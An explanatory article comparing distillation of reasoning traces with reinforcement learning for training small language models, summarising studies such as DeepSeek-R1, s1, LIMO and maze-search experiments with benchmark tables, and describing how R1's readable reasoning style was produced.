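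| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
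| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, easily beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on science and programming. One plausible reason is that GPQA, the science test, requires a lot of factual knowledge, which a small model can't store and a trace doesn't supply. The 32B student came within about 7 points of R1 on the AIME, though R1 has 671 billion parameters.

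### Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same model

In the paper's supplement on distillation, DeepSeek reports testing whether a small model, Qwen2.5-32B, could match these results through reinforcement learning of its own. It trained the base model on mathematics, coding and science problems for over 10,000 steps, with settings much like R1-Zero's, and called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. At 512 rollouts per step, this was more than 5 million attempts. The distilled model started from the same base.

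| Test | Large-scale RLVR | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. The reinforcement learning run doesn't seem to have failed, since its scores were close to those of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen team. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to train a small model, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

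The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek puts the training of R1-Zero and R1, including the creation of the dataset, at about 147,000 GPU-hours. The distilled model benefited from much of that work, so the test compares reinforcement learning on a 32B model with copying the results of reinforcement learning on a 671B model. The training data also differed. The reinforcement learning result comes from a single run in early 2025 that started directly from a base model, and a round of SFT beforehand might have narrowed the gap.

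A more recent test found an advantage for reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B on synthetic physics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with SFT on correct traces from a larger Qwen model. Each problem required the model to write its result as a Python function, which a program then tested.

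Both versions improved on every dataset. The gains from SFT were mostly on synthetic problems like those in training, while reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from textbooks and papers and on TPBench, a separate theoretical physics benchmark. This would be expected if SFT leaves a student poorly prepared for its own mistakes on unfamiliar problems, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The two results are compatible because Woodward and colleagues' model had already learned to reason from R1's traces, so it could solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to work.

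### How many traces a student needs

DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, but two projects in early 2025 found that around a thousand could be enough for large gains. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, each with a trace from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They removed failed requests, badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a random subject area and a question within it, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 areas.

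Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% with "budget forcing", which stops the model from ending its trace and adds the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then found the third after the added "Wait".

Muennighoff and colleagues kept incorrect solutions in their training data because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that their later version, s1.1, replaced the Gemini traces with R1's. Of the R1 traces, 63.0% were correct.

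*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only 817 examples. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They gathered solutions from people and several models, including R1, and discarded the wrong ones. They then studied the rest together and selected those with clear structure, detailed explanation at difficult points and frequent checking. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on these examples raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%.

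The two projects measured different starting scores for the same model, 26.7% and 16.5%, because Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per question, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 samples. The AIME also has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Small differences in the next table therefore mean little. The rows labelled Bespoke use a dataset of R1 traces from the company Bespoke Labs, and their scores come from Cetin and colleagues' paper.

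| Training data for a 32B Qwen model | Main source of traces | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO, 817 selected | Several, including R1 | 57.1% |
| s1, 1,000 selected | Gemini | 50.0% |
| s1, 1,000 random | Gemini | 36.7% |
| s1, all 59,000 | Gemini | 53.3% |
| Bespoke, 1,000 random | R1 | 46.7% |
| Bespoke, all 17,000 | R1 | 63.3% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 | R1 | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek, about 800,000 | R1 checkpoint | 72.6% |

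Training on a random thousand examples instead of the full set lowered scores by about 17 points for both the s1 and Bespoke data. For s1, carefully selecting the thousand recovered nearly all of that loss, and training on them took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. Selection can therefore replace a lot of data, but neither small set came close to DeepSeek's result, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples ever could.

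Ye and colleagues tested what makes a small training set effective. They sorted solutions to 500 of their problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on the AIME than the one trained on the worst. They also compared three sets of 500 problems, each set harder than the last, all with solutions by R1. The choice of problems alone changed the score by 16 points.

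The student's pretraining mattered even more. An older Qwen model of the same size, with less mathematics and code in its pretraining data, reached only 10.0% on the AIME after training on the same 817 examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that a few good examples can activate abilities the model already gained in pretraining, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest the same explanation for s1. The base model also largely determined how much RLVR could achieve.

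The small sets may not work equally well for every student. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat training on the full 8,523, and that such training can be a particularly effective alternative to SFT for smaller models with little data.

Open projects have built much larger datasets. OpenThoughts, the largest discussed here, began with 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, with solutions by R1, and its third version has 1.2 million. Ye and colleagues used the first version as a baseline and attributed its lower score to unfocused problem selection. Problem selection may be part of the reason, but their OpenThoughts model also scored 39.0% on a set of elementary problems in Chinese, well below the 56.7% of the model they started from. This suggests some fault in the training or testing, so the comparison is weak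 evidence against large datasets. When Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a much smaller but newer model, on 100,000 examples from the third version, it scored 50.0% on the AIME.

### Whether the student needs the whole trace

Training on long traces takes a lot of compute, and much of their text is repeated checks and abandoned attempts. Hwang and colleagues tested whether training a student requires the full traces. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, kept the beginning and the end, and removed about 20% of the tokens from the middle. The table gives average scores over the AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500.

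| Student and data | Full trace | Beginning and end | Beginning only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1.1 data | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% |

Removing the middle did no harm in any of the three cases and may have helped slightly, though gains of 1 to 2 points are too small to prove that incomplete traces are better. The differences between the cuts are more informative, because a student trained only on the ends of traces did clearly worse in the OpenThoughts3 tests. A trace's opening usually sets up the problem, and without it the student has to predict conclusions that depend on missing steps.

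Other ways of shortening the traces didn't do better than a simple cut. Randomly selecting steps lowered the 32B model's average from 73.5% to 70.9%. When Claude Sonnet 4 compressed the traces while trying to preserve their essential content, the average fell to 60.1%. A simple cut leaves the remaining text as the teacher wrote it, but Claude rewrote the traces, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that this disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning.

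To see why the middle matters less, the researchers removed different parts of finished traces and had a model write the answer again without retraining. The new answers were closest to the originals when the removed part came from the middle. Training students without the middle also made their very long traces, of over 15,000 tokens, shorter and their relatively short ones longer.

The same idea helped somewhat in reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and excluded the middle 20% of each trace from the update, though the model still wrote that part. The average score rose from 51.2% with ordinary GRPO to 52.4%. For the base version of the model, it rose from 25.8% to 34.5%, mostly because of gains on MATH-500.

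### Teachers trained to explain

In all these projects, the teacher learned to solve problems, and its traces later became training data for students. Cetin and colleagues, at the company Sakana AI, argue that solving and teaching are different skills, since a human teacher can explain a theorem well without having discovered it. They therefore gave a small model both the question and the correct solution, and used reinforcement learning to train it to write an explanation connecting the two.

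The reward comes from a second model that plays the student. It has two parts:

reward = (average log p + α × lowest log p) − λ × (average KL + α × highest KL)

In the first part, p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. In the second, KL measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at each token of the explanation, when the teacher is given the solution and the student isn't. The weights are α and λ. The formula includes the lowest and highest values so that one bad step in a long explanation still affects the score when the average is good.

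The second part of the reward keeps the teacher from just stating the answer. Suppose the explanation for the cafeteria problem is only "9". The student will give the solution a probability of perhaps 0.99, which makes the first part of the reward nearly perfect. But a student that has seen only the question might have given that "9" a probability of 0.05, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, was nearly certain of it. The KL at that token is a large penalty of about log(1/0.05), or 3.0. An explanation that starts with 23 − 20 = 3 makes each token easier to predict from the ones before it.

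This reward also avoids RLVR's problem with hard questions, because the teacher doesn't have to find the answer and even a poor explanation gets a score that training can improve on.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters for 125 steps on 17,000 problems in mathematics and coding. They then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's unedited explanations, and compared them with students trained on traces that R1 wrote for the same problems and another model cleaned up. They averaged the scores over AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

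| Student and number of examples | R1's traces | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 1,000 | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 7B, 17,000 | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 32B, 1,000 | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen 32B, 17,000 | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better in all four comparisons, even with a student more than four times its size. Its advantage was largest with 1,000 examples. With 17,000, the 32B students' AIME scores differed by only one problem, so the practical gain there is modest. It is more striking that a 7B model could match R1 at all as a source of training data.

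In another experiment, before any reinforcement learning, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' scores closely followed the ranking, with a correlation above 0.89, which supports the reward as a measure of how well an explanation teaches. R1's low-scoring traces often referred to tools the student didn't have, such as a calculator, or included jokes like "no pun intended".

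The method requires problems with known solutions. Because the teacher sees the answer while writing its explanations, they don't record a search and may contain fewer of the mistakes a student could learn to recover from. The teacher was still effective on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number, without having trained on it. Students trained on its Countdown explanations outperformed a model trained directly on the game by reinforcement learning.

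## What a student learns from a teacher's trace

Distillation trains the student to reproduce every token of the teacher's trace, whether it is a number, a turn to a new approach or a "hmm". The student could be learning the teacher's facts and calculations, the order of its steps, or just its writing style. A benchmark score doesn't show which of these it learned, so researchers have corrupted one aspect of the training traces at a time or compared teachers whose traces differ.

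### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They then retrained the student on each of several altered versions of the traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, including the AIME and MATH-500.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
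|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

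Li, Cao and colleagues found that training a student on traces with wrong answers or mostly wrong numbers lowered its score by only a few points, while shuffling the steps wiped out the whole gain from training. They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does.

The collapse at 100% suggests this is a little too strong. With 70% of the digits replaced, about 37% are still right, because 30% are untouched and a random replacement is right one time in ten. Each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time, so the right digit is still the best guess, and the student can keep using the arithmetic it learned in pretraining. When every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other, and the student learns to write nonsense. So the student probably learns from the numbers, but it doesn't need many correct ones because it can already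 calculate.

Students trained on traces with damaged structure still copied the teacher's style. After training on shuffled traces, students began over 92% of their responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as before training and wrote 9 times as many tokens, yet its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

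Deleting steps also shortens the traces, which may explain some of that loss. Shuffling doesn't shorten them, so it is better evidence that the links between steps matter. The sequence needn't be complete, though. Deleting a third of the steps left accuracy at 62.3%, and Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of each trace without harm.

Two further results suggest that the student isn't mainly acquiring knowledge. Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the student with LoRA, which updated fewer than 5% of its parameters and which earlier work had found weak at adding knowledge. The student did about as well as it had with full fine-tuning. Training on ordinary short solutions, which contain the mathematics but no false starts or checks, lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas training on the long traces raised it to 89.2%.

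### Distillation and RLVR from the same base model

If keywords are neither necessary nor sufficient, a student may be learning the habits that usually accompany them. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits by comparing a distilled model with three models that other groups had made by applying RLVR directly to the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model was trained on R1's traces, one for each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers.

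| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT Feb 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average tokens, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% | 60.0% | 13,975 |
| DAPO (RLVR) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% | 48.7% | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RLVR) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% | 57.7% | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (RLVR) | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% | 48.4% | 1,182 |
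| Base model | none | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 1,148 |

The distilled model did best on all of these tests. Training it also took less compute, not counting what DeepSeek used to train R1. The RLVR models had faults of their own that may exaggerate the gap. The DAPO model had trained only on problems with whole-number answers, and on one multiple-choice question it correctly answered "C" and then changed its answer to "3".

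Hu and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the distilled and DAPO models on the 2024 AIME. Conversational words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which they call anthropomorphic tokens, were common in the distilled model's responses and almost absent from the DAPO model's. The distilled model also used far more logical connectors, especially "but", "therefore" and "alternatively". Both models used mathematical terms such as "denote" and "simplify" about equally often.

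The distilled model's vocabulary closely resembled R1's, and the DAPO model's resembled the base model's. The DAPO result fits Kou and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning rarely introduces "wait" into a model that didn't already use it. But R1-Zero, which was also trained with RLVR, used words like "wait", so RLVR doesn't always produce a formal style.

To test whether these words affect accuracy, the researchers blocked the distilled model from generating 16 words and phrases, including "wait", "but", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as the DAPO model's score, and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. The model often used other wording to signal a change of approach. On one problem, it switched to Chinese and wrote the equivalent of "but wait".

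This is a bigger loss than Li, Cao and colleagues saw when they removed keywords from the training data. The two tests differ because a student that never learned the words can develop other ways of turning back, while a sudden ban interrupts a habit the student has already formed. Banning words as ordinary as "but" and "me" might hurt any model's writing.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o count how often a model tried a new approach and how often it reflected on whether the current one was working. With the ban, the student's first count fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per response on the 2024 AIME, and the second from 7.6 to 4.6. Both remained higher than in the RLVR models, so the student had evidently learned more than a list of words. The exact counts are less reliable, because GPT-4o's instructions gave phrases like "wait, maybe my approach is wrong here" as examples of what to look for.

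### Two teachers on the same problems

Students don't always benefit from learning to try many approaches. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as teachers on the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. They trained four students on each teacher's traces, using only traces with correct answers. The table shows the students' average scores over five mathematics tests.

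| Student | R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |

The gpt-oss traces produced the better student in all four cases. Neither longer training nor allowing three times as many tokens per answer closed the gap.

The students fitted R1's traces much better, with training loss settling at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. Li, Xi and colleagues traced the difference to R1's larger share of routine tokens, such as the digits in simple sums, which a student predicts almost perfectly. At words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "thus", Qwen3-8B's average loss after training was fairly similar for both teachers, at 1.53 and 1.78. A low loss can therefore mean that the traces have a lot of easy text, and is weak evidence of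 how well the student will reason.

The researchers think students trained on R1's traces do worse because R1 branches so often. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, label each step of a trace by its role. Steps that propose a new idea made up 33.3% of R1's traces and 22.5% of gpt-oss's, while steps that carry an idea forward made up 62.0% and 74.6%. R1 often dropped an idea before working it out. After proposing one, it went straight to another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss.

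Students inherited this pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen3-8B student trained on R1's traces was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than the student trained on gpt-oss's traces. The R1-trained student sometimes returned to an idea it had already abandoned.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Li, Xi and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students, students of gpt-oss lost considerably more accuracy than students of R1, and some of R1's students improved. This suggests that more of R1's steps were dispensable. The researchers then ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% when trained on the half with the lowest share, 57.4% on the full set, and 56.2% on the half with the highest share.

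Removing the longest 20% of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length doesn't explain this result. But filtering closed only about two fifths of the gap between the teachers for Qwen3-8B, and about a third for Qwen2.5-7B under the same token limit. Something else in the traces must also matter, and branching alone seems unlikely to explain Llama's 21-point gap.

This partly conflicts with the explanation from Hu and colleagues, who credit their student's success to the same readiness to try alternatives. But the comparisons cover different ranges. Hu and colleagues compared their student with RLVR models that changed approach much less often, whereas even gpt-oss, the less exploratory of the two teachers, proposes something new in more than a fifth of its steps. Learning to try alternatives may help a student up to a point and hurt it beyond that.

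### Traces that a program can check

Nobody can fully verify thousands of words of informal reasoning, so these studies rely on keywords and on labels from other models. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using traces from a search algorithm. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes.

The traces came from A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A* gives each cell a score equal to its distance from the start plus an estimate of its distance to the goal. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it and opens its neighbours. Each line of a trace records a cell that A* has opened or closed, with its two distances. A program can replay these lines and reject a trace if, for example, it enters a wall or closes a cell that was never open.

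Models trained on 500,000 correct traces often produced a valid path after an invalid trace. One model trained on mazes with narrow corridors and no loops, and another on grids with randomly placed walls. Each was then tested on the kind of maze it had trained on. The corridor model found a valid path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace. For the random-wall model, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. In a separate test on corridor mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the valid paths followed a valid trace.

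The researchers then swapped the traces between problems, so each maze and its correct path came with the search trace of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of valid paths.

| Training data | Corridor mazes | Cave-like mazes | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Corridors, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
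| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they found more paths than the models trained on correct traces. Models trained on a mixture of the two did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. They suggest that a trace may act like extra text in a prompt, making the right answer more likely whether or not a person can understand it.

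Reinforcement learning didn't reliably fix the traces. After 140 steps of GRPO, the random-wall model trained on correct traces found valid paths 89.1% of the time, up from 56.2%, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor model, that share stayed high. The reward depended only on the path, so it didn't favour valid traces.

### Whether to call a trace thinking

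The same research group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, argues from such results that researchers should stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. Its paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), argues that a trace resembles human scratch work because the model has trained on human text, and that this resemblance is no evidence that the words do the same job. When a person says "aha", something has changed in the person's mind, but when a model writes it, the paper says, the only difference at the next step is one more token in the context.

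Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments with ordinary pretrained models. In one, Llama and Qwen models learned question answering from incorrect traces paired with correct answers, and did better than models trained on correct traces. In another, long traces from R1 produced the most accurate students, but people rated those traces the least interpretable of the kinds tested. In a third, showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The group therefore recommends checking the answer itself. It claims only that users can't count on a trace having a readable meaning, not that traces never have one.

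The warning about trust seems sound and doesn't depend on the maze results. The claim that meaning makes no difference to what a student learns is much weaker, partly because of another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model over 20 times larger, on 50,000 corridor mazes with A* traces written as English sentences. On a related type of maze with long corridors, it found valid paths 99.3% of the time after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training without traces. On cave-like mazes, the figures were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%.

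Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces still greatly improved the pretrained model. But training on the paths alone improved it about as much. Correct traces worked better than swapped ones on all five types of maze, and swapped traces usually worked slightly worse than no traces. The advantage of irrelevant traces may therefore be limited to small models trained only on mazes.

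The position paper also cites Li, Cao and colleagues' result on corrupted digits as support, but their other tests are evidence against its claim. In one, a 32B student trained on traces with steps inserted from unrelated problems was less accurate than before training. This test doesn't exactly match the maze experiment, because a swapped A* trace is coherent from start to finish, while the inserted steps came from many different problems.

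Kou and colleagues' test with planted errors showed that even the word "wait" can carry some information. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* also describes patterns of activity inside the network that are unique to distilled Qwen models and that researchers can use to make a model overthink or reason more directly. These patterns would be surprising if the students had learned only new phrasing. Finding out whether a particular answer depends on a particular trace requires separate tests on finished models.

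### Which features students copy

Wording is the easiest feature to transfer. 32B students pick it up from fewer than a thousand examples, and it transfers even when the reasoning is scrambled. The teacher doesn't need to be strong. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Qwen models that stopped using their usual mathematical formatting after training on the outputs of an 8B Llama model. The post argues that a model reasons poorly in an unfamiliar style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* likewise finds that training a small model on a stronger model's polished answers can leave it worse at mathematics than training it on its own answers.

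In *Style over Substance* (2025), Lippmann and Yang studied stylistic patterns directly and found that students could perform comparably even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers. This is consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' tests, in which wrong answers reduced performance only slightly.

Students also copy the typical length of a teacher's traces, but they may not learn when a longer trace is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the length of models' traces with the time people take on the same problems. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.64 for the teachers, and the study concludes that their students mostly lost this link. One student in Li, Cao and colleagues' work, a 32B model, still wrote longer traces for harder problems, averaging 3,972 tokens on MATH-500 and 15,902 on the much harder AIME.

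Students also learn the habit of branching, and the evidence for this is best at 8B and 32B. The order of steps clearly matters at 32B, the only size at which Li, Cao and colleagues shuffled the steps. There is little evidence that students learn many facts from their teachers, but the students in these tests had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining. A weaker student might depend more on correct content.

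Copying may also weaken other skills. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on five skills. Supervised fine-tuning often produced large gains in one skill, such as calculation or spotting errors, while others fell below the base model's level. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept a more even profile across the skills. Hu and colleagues and both Li teams trained students with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether a larger student would copy its teacher as closely.

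## Training pipelines that combine the two methods

Imitation quickly teaches a model a style of reasoning, and reinforcement learning makes its answers more accurate, so developers often use one after the other. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* lists SFT followed by reinforcement learning as a common recipe among open-weight models, alongside distillation alone and merging the weights of finished models. R1 is the best-documented case. Its training started from R1-Zero's traces, and DeepSeek published scores for every stage.

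### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek wanted to fix two problems with R1-Zero. Its traces were hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing because it had trained only on checkable problems. DeepSeek made R1 in four stages:

1. Cold start: SFT on thousands of R1-Zero's traces, after heavy rewriting.
2. First reinforcement learning: rewards for right answers and for keeping to one language.
3. Large SFT round: about 800,000 samples, mostly correct and readable traces from the model that stage 2 produced.
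4. Final reinforcement learning: answer checks plus learned judges of helpfulness and safety.

The table gives percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First reinforcement learning | Large SFT round | Final R1 |
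|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek made the cold-start model by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base, the same base model that R1-Zero started from. R1-Zero scored only 15.6% on the AIME when its training began, so fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised the score by about 43 points. The cold-start model still scored 19 points below the trained R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then closed most of that gap.

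The large SFT round also started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 learned from the text of the first two stages but did not inherit their weights. Before its final reinforcement learning, R1 was in effect a distilled model, trained on the same dataset as the small Qwen and Llama students. At that point it scored 78.1% on the AIME, compared with 74.0% for the model that generated its traces. Keeping only the correct traces may explain why the student scored higher than its teacher, though the gap is only about one problem.

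R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on two benchmarks, finishing 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA. The more readable style may have reduced accuracy somewhat, and DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits allow. But the gaps could also have arisen because R1-Zero trained for longer, and late in its training its response limit was twice that of R1's first reinforcement learning stage. R1 also did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and much better on coding, so the evidence for a general loss of accuracy is mixed.

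### How DeepSeek made the voice

DeepSeek says it used the cold start mainly for product reasons. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning reads like someone thinking in the first person.

DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero attempts at each problem and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also prompted DeepSeek-V3 to translate each trace into the language of the question.

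R1-Zero usually gave only the final result after its trace, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a full solution from each trace. The prompt for this step banned colloquial language and any reasoning that wasn't in the trace. One of DeepSeek's samples from the later SFT round also pairs an informal trace with a formal solution. The trace includes "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" and mostly uses "I", while the solution uses "we".

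R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. The rewriting is the obvious source of this change, since no reward in the first two stages depended on pronouns. DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and denies that they show human-like intelligence. It also warns that these patterns may lead users to trust the model too much.

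R1-Zero had already written "Wait, wait." on its own, so some of the human tone predates the rewriting. But a model distilled from R1 also copies the choices of R1's annotators. Hu and colleagues found that a student of R1 used far more conversational words than a model trained with RLVR alone. Part of that difference probably comes from DeepSeek's editing, and a teacher with unedited traces might have produced a less conversational student.

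The cold start also included deliberately short traces. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them for questions such as 1 + 1, following examples like "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4." These traces may explain R1's brevity on such sums better than reinforcement learning does.

### The reward for keeping to one language

In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the rewards for accuracy and format:

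language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

If the target language is English, a 1,000-word trace with 900 English words scores 0.9. A correct answer adds 1, so a mixed-language trace with a correct answer still scores higher than an all-English trace with a wrong one.

The language reward has more influence on easy questions because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose all 16 rollouts are correct and well formatted, but 8 are entirely in English and 8 are only 90% in English. Without the language reward, every advantage would be zero. With it, the mean language reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the English traces get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. Right and wrong answers get the same advantages when half of a group is correct. On a question where half the answers are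 wrong, the same difference in language changes the advantage by only about 0.2.

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on its distilled Qwen 7B model. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent over about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas traces from training without it gradually mixed languages more. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the small loss because people prefer readable traces.

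So starting from clean traces did not keep the model in one language. An answer check doesn't depend on the language of the trace, and any feature of the trace that it doesn't reward can drift during training. The test doesn't show how large the effect was in R1, which is almost 100 times bigger than the model tested. A related flaw remains in R1, which may reason in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

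### The large SFT round and the final rewards

DeepSeek had filtered messy traces out of the 800,000-sample dataset, so the base model learned through SFT to write like the tidier ones. R1's traces are therefore legible partly because of this filtering, and partly because of the rewriting and the language reward.

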